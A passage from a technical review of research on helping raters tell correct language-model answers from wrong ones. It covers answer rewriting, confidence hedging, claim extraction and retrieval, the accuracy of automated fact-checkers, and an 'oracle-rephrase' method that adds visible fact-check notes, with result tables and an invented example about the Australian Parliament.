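| MMLU | +0.069, +0.023, −0.072 | +0.049, −0.076, −0.129 | +0.004, +0.035, +0.168 | +0.021, +0.020, +0.059 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.101, −0.225, −0.167 | −0.016, −0.105, −0.082 | +0.100, +0.052, +0.096 | +0.043, +0.002, +0.047 |

In mathematics, raters caught more of the wrong answers they had accepted unaided. Zhu and colleagues say this didn't make correct answers harder to recognise. That is nearly right, but Llama's scores on correct MATH500 answers fell slightly.

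On TruthfulQA, the rewrites made wrong answers harder to catch. Among the wrong answers that raters had accepted unaided, their accuracy fell by 0.101, 0.225 and 0.167 for the three models. For Tulu, raters rejected 42% of those answers with the original justification but only 19.5% with the rewritten one. Raters also accepted more of the correct answers, so the rewrites made them more trusting, even though the rewriter had instructions to expose errors and not to persuade.

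### Why samples agree on a false belief

Comparing samples works when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gets 17 × 24 right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of twelve wrong totals, each 5% of the time. If its first answer is 398, five more attempts will include another 398 less than a quarter of the time, and on average two of them will give 408. This disagreement is a useful sign that the first answer may be wrong.

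If the model holds a false belief, the alternative answers are likely to repeat it. A model that has read many times that the first federal Parliament met in Sydney might give that answer 80% of the time. At least three of five alternatives will then give that answer in 94% of cases. The samples all come from the same model, so they aren't independent sources. A rewriter that takes their agreement as confirmation will make the false claim sound more certain, which is probably what happened on TruthfulQA.

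Tan, Sun and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They took a model's top answer to a trivia or science question, sampled fifteen more answers, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller models or slightly more common.

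They also tested a detector that looks for differences in meaning among samples. When a model's errors varied, the detector ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one 82–92% of the time. For self-consistent errors the figure was 36–54%, and guessing would give 50%. This failure results partly from how the researchers chose those errors, since they selected them for their lack of disagreement, but a rewriter that relies on disagreement would have the same trouble detecting them. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause.

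The problem may be worse for models that reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off across 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

Drawing the alternatives from a different model might help. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But different models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU and found that when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including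 those on questions Llama got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. A second model therefore catches many errors by answering correctly, but when it is also wrong, it often makes the same mistake.

A model can also check its own claims one at a time. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and revises the draft. This could help if the model can correctly state where Parliament first sat but got it wrong in a longer argument. If the model has learned that the answer is Sydney, it will probably give the same answer to the narrower question.

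### Hedging the doubtful answers

A model's confidence might indicate which answers are unreliable, even when its samples agree. If so, a rewriter could hedge only those answers. Zhu and colleagues measured a model's confidence in three ways: the probability it gave to the words of its response, a confidence score it reported when asked, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They ranked the responses by each measure and hedged the least confident ones, increasing the share they hedged from 0% to 100%.

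If confidence tracked correctness well, the score should have peaked in the middle, with most wrong answers hedged and most correct ones left alone. It usually peaked at one end instead, most often with every response hedged. Even the best setting typically gained less than 0.02. Hedging every response mostly makes raters more suspicious of all of them, which does little to raise balanced verifiability.

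An experiment with people was more encouraging. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that people could better tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones when the explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", depending on the model's internal confidence. Participants estimated the probability that a model's answer to an MMLU or trivia question was correct. With ordinary explanations, they gave a random correct answer a higher probability than a random wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 75–78% for the models' internal confidence.

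Several differences could explain why hedging worked here. Steyvers and colleagues used three levels of confidence instead of hedged and unhedged text, and chose questions spread evenly across the models' confidence range, so the wording had more to convey. Their participants also gave probabilities, so a small loss of confidence counted, while Zhu and colleagues' raters had to say yes or no. Steyvers and colleagues also assigned the wording independently of the model's confidence and afterwards kept only the judgments where the two matched, so nobody was shown a matched set of explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people's own answers became no more accurate.

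A model's confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is wrong, so the claim that "models don't know when they are wrong" is too strong. It is worth reporting to people, but it can't reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence.

In the same experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They did about as well with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A" as with a full explanation.

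### Choosing among several answers

A developer can also generate several answers and show the rater the best one, instead of rewriting a single answer. Zhu and colleagues did this on MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They tested several rules for choosing among five candidates: the shortest, the longest, the one with the fewest steps, the one with the most steps, the one with the highest confidence on each of their three measures, and, on MATH500 only, the one the model itself chose. They compared each rule with random choice, using a single model as the rater.

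No rule raised the balanced verifiability score for every model on both benchmarks. Choosing the answer with the highest probability of "True" made Tulu 8.8 points more accurate on MATH500 but raised its score by only 0.006. The same rule made Llama 4.0 points more accurate but lowered its score by 0.050.

A few rules looked consistent on one benchmark. The answer with the most steps scored better for all three models on MATH500, as did the shortest answer on MMLU-Pro. But with this many rules, chance alone should produce about two results like these, so it would take a new test to show whether mathematics needs more working and factual answers need less padding.

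### What further training changes

A base model has only learned to predict text. Before release, developers train it on example answers and then usually on ratings, which is called preference training. Zhu and colleagues measured Tulu and OLMo2 at four points in this process and concluded that the score stagnates while accuracy rises. Their own appendix gives a better picture than that. From the base model to the final one, the score rose in both families on all four benchmarks they tested, including the two factual ones:

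| Model and benchmark | v_bal | Wrongly accepted | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Rightly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, MMLU | 0.557 → 0.648 | 0.298 → 0.320 | 0.842 → 0.835 | 0.312 → 0.494 | 0.777 → 0.941 |
| Tulu, MMLU-Pro | 0.572 → 0.700 | 0.413 → 0.514 | 0.908 → 0.862 | 0.217 → 0.532 | 0.750 → 0.891 |
| OLMo2, MMLU | 0.601 → 0.654 | 0.476 → 0.479 | 0.908 → 0.844 | 0.239 → 0.405 | 0.779 → 0.890 |
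| OLMo2, MMLU-Pro | 0.582 → 0.678 | 0.549 → 0.581 | 0.929 → 0.919 | 0.204 → 0.364 | 0.646 → 0.848 |

These gains are as large as any from rewriting. Most of them came from correct answers, which raters became much better at recognising. The scores for wrong answers changed much less, apart from a rise of 0.10 in one group for Tulu on MMLU-Pro. Some of the improvement may reflect tidier text, since base models often write rambling or unfinished answers. The models also answered more questions correctly after training, so the groups no longer contain the same questions.

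The conclusion fits preference training better. On GSM8K, preference training lowered Tulu's score from 0.854 to 0.823, and raters' accuracy on wrong answers they had accepted unaided fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent and therefore more convincing. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it also lowered most of the scores for wrong answers, but raters accepted so many more correct answers that the overall score still rose.

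### Larger models and wrong answers

The large models DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick all had very low scores on wrong MMLU answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.052 in the wrongly accepted group and 0.275 in the rightly rejected group, Grok-4 scored 0.073 and 0.198, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.166 and 0.353. The three small models scored higher, from 0.320 to 0.479 in the first group and from 0.657 to 0.844 in the second.

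Qwen3 fits this pattern less well. Zhu and colleagues list it among the frontier models, but the version they used has only 8 billion parameters, about as many as the small models. It had the highest TruthfulQA score of the seven, 0.673, and answered more questions correctly than any other small model.

More persuasive writing could explain the larger models' low scores, but so could shared beliefs. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more errors in common, even when they come from different companies. When one model judged another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. If DeepSeek-V3 and a model rater both believe that Parliament met in Sydney, the rater will accept the answer however badly DeepSeek-V3 argues for it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reviews research in which model judges without a reference answer agreed with human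 experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer themselves. People might judge some of these answers better, or the writing might persuade them too, but we can't tell which from an experiment with model raters.

Grading mistakes could also account for some of the gap. Zhu and colleagues used a simple program to extract the chosen letter from each factual answer, and counted the answer as wrong if the program found no letter. If that answer was right, a rater who accepted it would lose credit for a correct judgment. An error in the benchmark's answer key has the same effect. Only about 33 of DeepSeek-V3's 200 MMLU answers were marked wrong. If the key were wrong on just 3% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3 answered those correctly, about six of the 33 would be right. Six is too few to explain a score of 0.052, but the same six questions would lower a weaker model's score much less,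 because it makes many more real errors.

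## Checking an answer's claims against a trusted source

A rewriter that has only the model's own text usually can't tell which factual claims are false. A trusted source can help if a program correctly picks out the claims, finds the relevant evidence and interprets it. A mistake at any step can end up in the rewritten answer, where a rater may believe it.

Two earlier systems established this method. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split model-written biographies into short statements with one piece of information each and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used Google Search instead and rewrote each statement so that it made sense by itself. By 2025, when Xu, Zhang and colleagues published *JointCQ*, the standard process was to split the answer into claims, write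 search queries, retrieve evidence and judge each claim.

### Turning an answer into claims

A claim is self-contained if someone who has never seen the answer can understand it. "The Australian Parliament sat in Sydney before it moved to Canberra in 1927" is a self-contained claim, unlike "Sydney" on its own. Xu and colleagues test whether each claim is self-contained, whether the question and answer support everything in it, and whether the claims together cover every checkable fact in the text. They treat the question as part of the text because many answers make little sense without it.

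The answer's text must support each extracted claim, whether or not the claim is true. If the answer gives Sydney when the correct city is Melbourne, the claim must also give Sydney. A program that changed it to Melbourne would hide the error that the checker is supposed to find.

Pronouns often make a claim hard to check on its own. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about Mount Rainier whose second sentence begins with "It" and calls the mountain one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes. A search engine given only this sentence can't identify the volcano. In the paper's method, the model therefore names the subject of every sentence while dividing the answer, before it breaks the sentences into separate facts.

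Extracting claims can also change their meaning. "Many people believe that Parliament met in Sydney" may be true, but a program could wrongly shorten it to "Parliament met in Sydney", which is false. *VetScore* (2026) describes a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions. A manual review of how 120 segments were split into claims found problems in 11 (9%). Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three left claims that needed further splitting, two left a pronoun or other reference unresolved, and one produced an uninformative claim. None of the splits invented or omitted a fact.

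The researchers then corrected the faulty splits and ran the check again. The scores for those segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. Extraction therefore seems to be a small source of error here, although one altered word could reverse the verdict on the most important claim without changing the average much.

Even a rewording that keeps the facts can affect the verdict. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 models check claims against figures and tables from scientific papers, before and after another model reworded the claims. Accuracy rarely changed much, but a more cautious tone made all 11 models more likely to call a claim supported. When the evidence refuted the claim, the probability of this error rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of the overall shift is reasonable,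 because "about 46.6%" is easier to support than "46.6%". Still, a program that softens claims as it extracts them will let a few more false ones through.

### How finely to split

When a claim combines several facts, the checker may accept all of it after finding evidence for only part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in its results. In the Sydney answer, one sentence might combine the true claim that the capital had to be in New South Wales with the false claim that Parliament met in Sydney. A checker that finds the true claim in the constitution may accept the whole sentence.

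Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem. Suppose the program shortens the false claim to "Parliament met in Sydney", dropping "federal" and "until Canberra was ready". The shortened claim is true of the state parliament of New South Wales, so the checker finds good evidence for it and passes it.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a conflict between isolating facts and keeping the context that gives them meaning. It proposes using the small pieces to find evidence, then scoring that evidence against the full claim. For example, a page about the state parliament matches "Parliament met in Sydney" but not the full claim about where the federal Parliament sat before 1927.

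*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, splitting a text into small claims didn't consistently improve accuracy across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths. A plausible explanation, from Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, is that splitting helps only if each small claim gets its own evidence.

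Researchers split 399 complicated rumours, posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators then picked out the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each claim. When a model received each smaller claim with the evidence picked for it, it judged the original rumours better than it did without splitting. When it received the same full set of evidence with every smaller claim, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse. The second result also held on two other collections of claims.

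The improvement is probably close to the most that a real system could achieve, because people had chosen the evidence and, in the best-case test, the model also received their verdict on each small claim. A program that splits an answer into claims should run a separate search for each one. Otherwise, leaving the answer whole may work better.

### Finding evidence for each claim

A claim often makes a poor search query. Someone who searches for "Australian Parliament met in Sydney until 1927" may get pages about the state parliament, because the false detail is part of the query. Searching for "Where did the Australian Parliament sit before 1927?" should lead more directly to the correct answer, Melbourne.

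Xu and colleagues trained a model to write each claim and its query together, using 1,800 examples that another model had filtered for quality. A good query had to be relevant to the claim, focused on one idea and natural enough for a search engine. When they searched with the claims themselves instead of the queries, the overall F1 score fell by 4.82 points. F1 combines recall, the share of real errors that a checker flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are real errors.

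Yan and colleagues compared several ways to search for evidence about long answers written by GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, before any correction of the answers. Roughly, coverage is how much of the answer the evidence supports, and precision is how much of the retrieved evidence is useful.

| What the program searches with | Coverage | Precision |
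|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 0.437 | 0.660 |
| Questions about the answer | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| Separate facts from the answer | 0.665 | 0.756 |

Searching with the whole answer missed much of its content. Searching with questions covered more but returned irrelevant pages, since a model may ask how tall Mount Rainier is when the answer doesn't mention its height. Searching with separate facts had the best coverage and precision. On another collection, however, searching with the whole answer was slightly more precise than searching with separate facts (0.887 compared with 0.862), although its coverage was again much lower.

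### Documents, web search or a stronger model

The simplest trusted source is a fixed collection of documents, such as a copy of Wikipedia or a library of statutes. The developer can inspect it, knows how old it is and can quote it to the rater. But it may not cover the claim being checked. The Australian constitution, for example, would show that Parliament had to sit in Melbourne, but not whether New South Wales was the oldest colony.

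Web search covers far more but gives the developer less control over quality. Xu and colleagues pass the top ten Google snippets to the checker. Yan and colleagues retrieve five pages through Bing, split them into four-sentence passages and keep only the best match. The results depend on the query and the ranking, and the same search may return different pages later.

The third option is to have a stronger model check the claims, as Zhu and colleagues do with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in oracle-rephrase. This is convenient, and a strong model may supply facts that are hard to find with one search. But it is less reliable than the name "oracle" suggests, because it lacks facts from after its training. If it doesn't look anything up, the rater also has no passage to read.

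Developers can also combine sources. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use web search, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. All three contained the actor Chadwick Boseman's birthday, but the short entry from the database would be quicker for a rater to read than the long paragraph from Wikipedia.

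None of these experiments tried all three kinds of source on the same claims. The closest is by Xu and colleagues, whose system used Google Search and two models with 14 billion parameters. It had the highest overall accuracy on both of their benchmarks, beating strong general-purpose models including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1. This suggests that search can make up for a weaker checker, but the researchers had also trained one of the smaller models to extract claims and write queries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

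### Irrelevant, conflicting and outdated sources

Answers are harder to check against a long source text. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested six automated checkers on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers that models wrote from supplied texts. All six did worse when the supplied text was over 5,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a plain instruction to judge the answer, had the smallest drop, from an F1 score of 0.712 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on the long ones. The long texts may have had harder questions, so length might not explain the whole drop, but the result is still a good reason to give a checker a few relevant passages instead of entire pages.

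Yan and colleagues keep only the best-matching passage, so when sources conflict, the choice between them depends on a ranking model's score for relevance, not reliability. A travel blog that directly describes federal politicians arriving in Sydney could outrank the constitution, and the checker would then never receive the more reliable source.

Xie and colleagues provide an indirect measure of how much a verdict depends on the source. They had a model judge claims that people had already judged against a document. With the original documents, the model agreed with the human verdict on 77.2% of the examples, and they kept its explanations for those. With documents from the three tools, they found acceptable new evidence for only 54.1%. This suggests that a verdict reached with one source often can't be reproduced with another. The difference between the two percentages includes claims for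 which the tools found nothing useful, as well as any real conflicts between sources.

Old sources cause similar problems. Akhter and colleagues limited their evidence to news articles published within two days of each event, and annotators found it insufficient or ambiguous for 34% of the small claims. Rumours about such events usually get resolved within hours or days, so later sources would probably have settled many of these claims. A checker with old documents should ideally answer "not verifiable" to claims about newer events. But if a fact has changed, such as who is president of a country, the checker may confidently reject a true claim. A stronger model that relies on memory has the same problem.

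### Why missing support isn't refutation

Oracle-rephrase uses three verdicts. When the source is a document, a claim counts as correct if the document supports it, incorrect if the document contradicts it, and not verifiable if the document does neither. For example, the claim that the federal Parliament met in Sydney is not verifiable from a history of the city that never mentions Parliament. It would count as incorrect if the document placed Parliament in Melbourne at the time.

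Separating false claims from unverified ones matters because unverified claims are common. In the rumours that Akhter and colleagues studied, annotators marked 57.7% of the small claims as true, 34.1% as unverified and 8.3% as false. A checker that treated every unsupported claim as false would reject about 42% of the claims, but the evidence would contradict only a fifth of those.

If a source should mention something a claim says but doesn't, the omission can be evidence against the claim. For example, someone missing from a complete list of Australian prime ministers was never prime minister. But a checker has to know that the list is complete, and it usually can't assume that a few search results are complete.

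Researchers often reduce the three verdicts to two, in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues count a statement as unfaithful if the supplied text contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Xu and colleagues count an unverifiable claim as containing no error. Yan and colleagues use a checker that reports only whether it found a conflict, so an unsupported claim passes. If the source doesn't mention the Sydney claim, the first system would flag it and the other two would accept it. Each choice suits some purpose, but raters are better served by keeping the third verdict, since it shows which claims still need checking.

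Marking a claim "unverified" also does less damage than giving a wrong verdict. Akhter and colleagues gave a model imperfect verdicts on the small claims in each rumour and asked it to judge the rumour as a whole. Errors where the checker abstained misled the model much less than confident mistakes. This is to be expected, because a model can still use the other claims when one is unverified, whereas a false verdict gives it something wrong to reason from.

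### How accurate automated checkers are

Chen and colleagues tested automated checkers on four benchmarks. Human annotators labelled the answers in three of them, while the fourth, HaluEval, uses errors that its creators planted. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, gives the accuracy of a program that approves every answer.

| Benchmark | Errors in the answers | Accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Accuracy of approving everything |
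|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 74.9% | about 65% |
| Dolly | Natural | 69.7% | about 57% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 80.6% | about 82% |
| HaluEval | Planted | 81.5% | about 50% |

The highest score on natural errors was 80.6%, on RAGTruth. Approving every answer would have scored slightly higher, at about 82%, because only about 18% of the answers contained an error. The checker was still useful because it caught 86% of the bad answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged had no error.

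Planted errors also make checkers look more accurate than they are. HaluEval created its errors by telling a model to write wrong answers, and these are easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own. A small model trained for the task reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

Other tests give similar figures. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.3% on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten sets of human-labeled claims. Their own model, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 74.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on supported and unsupported claims, so approving every claim would score 50%. Xu and colleagues' system, which had to find its own evidence, judged 74.2% of answers correctly on a benchmark in English and Chinese and 80.6% on a smaller Chinese one.

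These results come from old models, and current ones should do better. It is hard to tell how much better, partly because the human labels are sometimes wrong too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, barely more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels for each answer. If a benchmark has only one label per claim, a checker that is more accurate than the annotators will have some of its correct judgements marked wrong.

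TRIVIA+ and LLM-AggreFact also test only attribution. The checker doesn't have to find the text, and the text doesn't have to be right.

### How checking errors add up

A checker's chance of making at least one error grows with the number of claims in an answer. Suppose an answer contains nine true claims and one false one, and a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one true claim is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, and the chance that it flags only the false claim is 0.9 × 0.95⁹, or about 57%.

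On average, such an answer gets 0.9 correct flags and 0.45 mistaken ones, so a third of the flags are wrong. A rater who trusts every flag will believe quite a few false corrections, and the rewriter may introduce errors by acting on them.

False flags do more harm if the rater rejects any answer with a flag. Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use a similar rule, counting an answer as bad if any part of it fails. The checker would wrongly flag at least one claim in 40% of entirely correct answers with ten claims. If the program split the same text into twenty claims, that share would rise to 64%, unless the smaller claims were easier to check. To keep the share below 10% with ten claims, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of true claims.

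The checkers with published scores fall far short of this. A checker that was right 75% of the time on both true and false claims would wrongly flag at least one of the nine true claims in 92% of answers. Real answers probably contain many easy claims, so the actual figure would be lower, but a developer should measure it before showing flags to raters.

The average of 0.45 false alarms holds whether or not the errors are independent, but the 37% chance of at least one false alarm depends on independence. A single bad source can make the checker reject several related claims together. In the extreme case, it would wrongly flag all nine true claims in 5% of answers and none in the rest.

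The final answer can also be right even when the checker flags a false claim. A model might correctly answer "Melbourne" but add the wrong year for the move to Canberra. The checker should flag the year, but the rater should still accept the answer.

### When the checker shares the answering model's errors

The 90% figure assumes that the checker is equally good at catching any model's mistakes. If it learned the same falsehoods as the answering model, it will miss more of that model's errors. Suppose it learned the falsehoods behind 40% of the errors and passes all of those, but catches 90% of the rest. It then catches 54% of the errors (0.6 × 0.9). It may still wrongly flag 5% of true claims, so the rater sees about as many false alarms but far fewer useful warnings.

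A developer could easily miss this by testing the checker on another model's mistakes, since it might still catch 90% of those. The test should use the answering model's own mistakes.

One way to reduce shared errors is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether such a checker also has to be stronger. They gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and measured how surprising it found the answer. If the answer has *T* tokens (words or parts of words) and the second model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the surprise is

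exp(−(1/*T*) × (log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T)).

A high value means that the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer. The researchers measured how often a random wrong answer had a higher value than a random correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the average score over 15 pairs of models was 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The second model's values can therefore reveal errors that the answering model makes with confidence.

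On MMLU, a same-sized checker from another model family did about as well as a much stronger one. Average scores calculated from the published results were 0.775 for five same-sized pairs, in which the checker was 5 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the answering model, and 0.791 for the four pairs with the largest accuracy gaps, 29 to 47 points. Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation between the gap and the score (0.12), but their figure leaves out two pairs in which the models were about equally accurate. Including those pairs raises the correlation to about 0.32, which could still easily be due to chance with 15 pairs.

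On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a stronger checker did help. The correlation was 0.63 when the models received a passage with the question, and the published results give 0.61 without one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that multiple-choice questions mainly need a checker that makes different mistakes, while open-ended questions need a checker with more knowledge. This seems reasonable, since a multiple-choice answer has only a few alternatives. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the pairs with the largest gaps also had the weakest answering models, whose errors may be easier to catch.

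Models of the same size can also differ in accuracy. Only one same-sized pair was equally accurate on MMLU, and when OLMo-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers in that pair, the score was just 0.584. The evidence for using a same-sized model as the checker therefore comes mostly from checkers that were somewhat better at the test than the models they checked.

The clearest failure was on TriviaQA, where Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers and scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The two models were about equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the low score to shared gaps in knowledge. Differences in wording may also have contributed, because the measure penalises correct answers that the checker would have worded differently. Mistral's uncertainty about its own answers was a much better guide to whether they were correct, scoring 0.85.

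These experiments measure surprise at short answers from models with at most 8 billion parameters. They don't test verdicts on separate claims, so they can't show how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 performs in oracle-rephrase. One comparison does bear on how to ask for a verdict. Asking the checker directly whether an MMLU answer was correct scored 0.518, barely better than guessing, while having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.756.

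A small checker can answer a question correctly but fail to use that answer when judging someone else's, though the direct question gave it no room to reason and a larger model would surely do better. Having the checker answer first takes more computing, but it then chooses "Melbourne" or "Sydney" before a persuasive justification can influence it.

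## Adding visible fact-check notes to the answer

Oracle-rephrase, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose for factual questions, shows raters which claims a checker found to be false. It writes the checker's objections into the justification as bracketed notes and keeps the original claims beside them. The checker, which they call the oracle, is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than the three small ones whose answers it checks.

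Zhu and colleagues designed the method to test whether the earlier rewrites failed on factual questions because the rewriter lacked the information to spot false claims. They describe oracle-rephrase and reflect-and-rephrase as "early demonstrations" that outside information can make errors easier to detect, and they leave extending either method to broader settings for later work.

### How the notes get into the text

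Tulu3.1-8B, the small model that wrote the other rewrites, does everything except the checking:

1. Tulu reads the question and the answer and lists every claim that someone could check. The prompt asks for facts such as dates and definitions, but also for calculations, causal claims and steps of reasoning. Each claim has to make sense by itself.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each claim in a separate request. It labels the claim correct, incorrect or not verifiable and gives a short explanation.
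3. Tulu rewrites the justification using these verdicts. It leaves correct claims unmarked, adds a note describing the problem after each incorrect claim, and adds "This claim could not be verified" after each unverifiable one.

Here is an invented example, based on the answer about the Australian Parliament. Tulu might extract four claims, which Claude judges as follows:

| Claim | Verdict | Explanation |
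|---|---|---|
| New South Wales was the oldest of the colonies that federated in 1901. | Correct | It was founded in 1788. |
| Sydney was the capital of New South Wales. | Correct | It was and still is. |
| The constitution required the national capital to be in New South Wales. | Correct | Section 125 requires this. |
| The federal Parliament met in Sydney until Canberra was ready. | Incorrect | It sat in Melbourne from 1901 to 1927. |

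Tulu's new justification could then read:

> New South Wales was the oldest of the colonies that federated in 1901, and Sydney was its capital. The constitution required the national capital to be in New South Wales. Parliament therefore met in Sydney until Canberra was ready (NOTE: Parliament sat in Melbourne from 1901 to 1927). The answer is Sydney.

The last sentence contradicts the note because the prompt requires Tulu to keep the final answer, even when it is wrong. Raters therefore still judge the answer the model gave.

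The prompt also requires Tulu to keep the notes explicit and separate from the prose. Reflect-and-rephrase is less strict, since its rewriter can express doubt just by making a sentence more tentative. A rater can miss an added "possibly" much more easily than a note in brackets.

### Weak points in the prompts

Claude judges each claim from what it learned in training, because it gets no documents. It also gets the question and the full answer, which help when Tulu has worded a claim badly but expose Claude to the whole persuasive justification while it judges one sentence of it.

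The definition of "not verifiable" is confusing. It covers matters of opinion and claims that nobody could verify without "additional context or external knowledge". Taken literally, the second category includes nearly every historical fact, since nobody can tell from an answer alone where a parliament sat. Claude presumably interpreted the instruction more sensibly, or the notes would have been of little use. But the definition leaves unclear what Claude should do when it doesn't know whether a claim is true.

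It is also unclear how much of Claude's explanation reaches the rater. Zhu and colleagues describe Tulu's input for the rewrite as pairs of claims and judgments. If those pairs leave out the explanations, Tulu has to describe each error from its own knowledge. It could then mark the claim about Sydney as wrong but fail to give the right city, Melbourne.

Tulu also rewrites the whole justification to add the notes, so it can drop a note, attach it to the wrong sentence or change a claim that Claude approved. A simple program that inserted each note after the relevant sentence would be safer because it would leave the rest of the text unchanged. However, a claim that Tulu pieced together from several sentences would have no obvious place for its note.

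### The gains on MMLU and TruthfulQA

Zhu and colleagues tested oracle-rephrase on MMLU and TruthfulQA. They used the same 200 questions per benchmark, three answering models and three model raters as for the other rewrites. The table shows balanced verifiability before and after the rewrite, then the change in raters' accuracy within each of the score's four groups.

| Benchmark and model | v_bal | Change | Wrongly accepted | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Rightly accepted |
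|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama | 0.625 → 0.711 | +0.086 | +0.216 | +0.139 | −0.023 | +0.014 |
| MMLU, Tulu | 0.657 → 0.723 | +0.066 | +0.191 | +0.029 | −0.001 | +0.046 |
| MMLU, OLMo2 | 0.640 → 0.685 | +0.045 | +0.094 | −0.033 | +0.083 | +0.038 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 0.636 → 0.705 | +0.069 | +0.075 | +0.145 | +0.014 | +0.043 |
| TruthfulQA, Tulu | 0.685 → 0.723 | +0.038 | +0.048 | +0.028 | +0.037 | +0.039 |
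| TruthfulQA, OLMo2 | 0.670 → 0.696 | +0.026 | −0.001 | +0.046 | +0.013 | +0.045 |

The score rose in all six cases, by 0.025 to 0.057 more than it did with the best rewrite that lacked an outside source. If the notes had no effect and each case were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all six would rise one time in 64. The cases aren't independent, because they share questions and raters, but the gains are still much more consistent than with anything else Zhu and colleagues tried on factual questions.

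On MMLU, the notes helped most with wrong answers that raters had accepted unaided, which is where raters most need help. Raters rejected 29% of those answers with Llama's original justifications and 51% with the notes added. The share rose from 40% to 59% for Tulu and from 48% to 58% for OLMo2. Even after a much stronger model had checked every extracted claim, raters still accepted 41% to 49% of these wrong answers.

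These percentages are based on few answers. Llama got about 75 of the 200 MMLU questions wrong. If half of those answers were in the wrongly accepted group, Llama's gain of 0.216 amounts to about eight more correct rejections per rater. The same calculation for OLMo2's gain of 0.094 gives about four.

For OLMo2 on MMLU, about two-thirds of the total gain came from correct answers, mostly those that raters had rejected unaided. The method adds nothing to correct claims, so the rewriting itself is a more likely cause than the notes. When Tulu rewrote OLMo2's justifications as numbered steps, without any fact-checking, raters' accuracy on the same group rose by 0.140, compared with 0.083 for oracle-rephrase. Raters may just find a small model's text easier to believe after another model has rewritten it.

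The notes don't seem to have made raters wary of correct answers. Accuracy rose in all six cases on correct answers that raters had accepted unaided, and fell by at most 0.023 on other correct answers. False alarms were therefore rare or didn't convince raters, though Zhu and colleagues don't report how many notes Claude's verdicts produced or how many were wrong.

### Why the notes caught fewer errors on TruthfulQA

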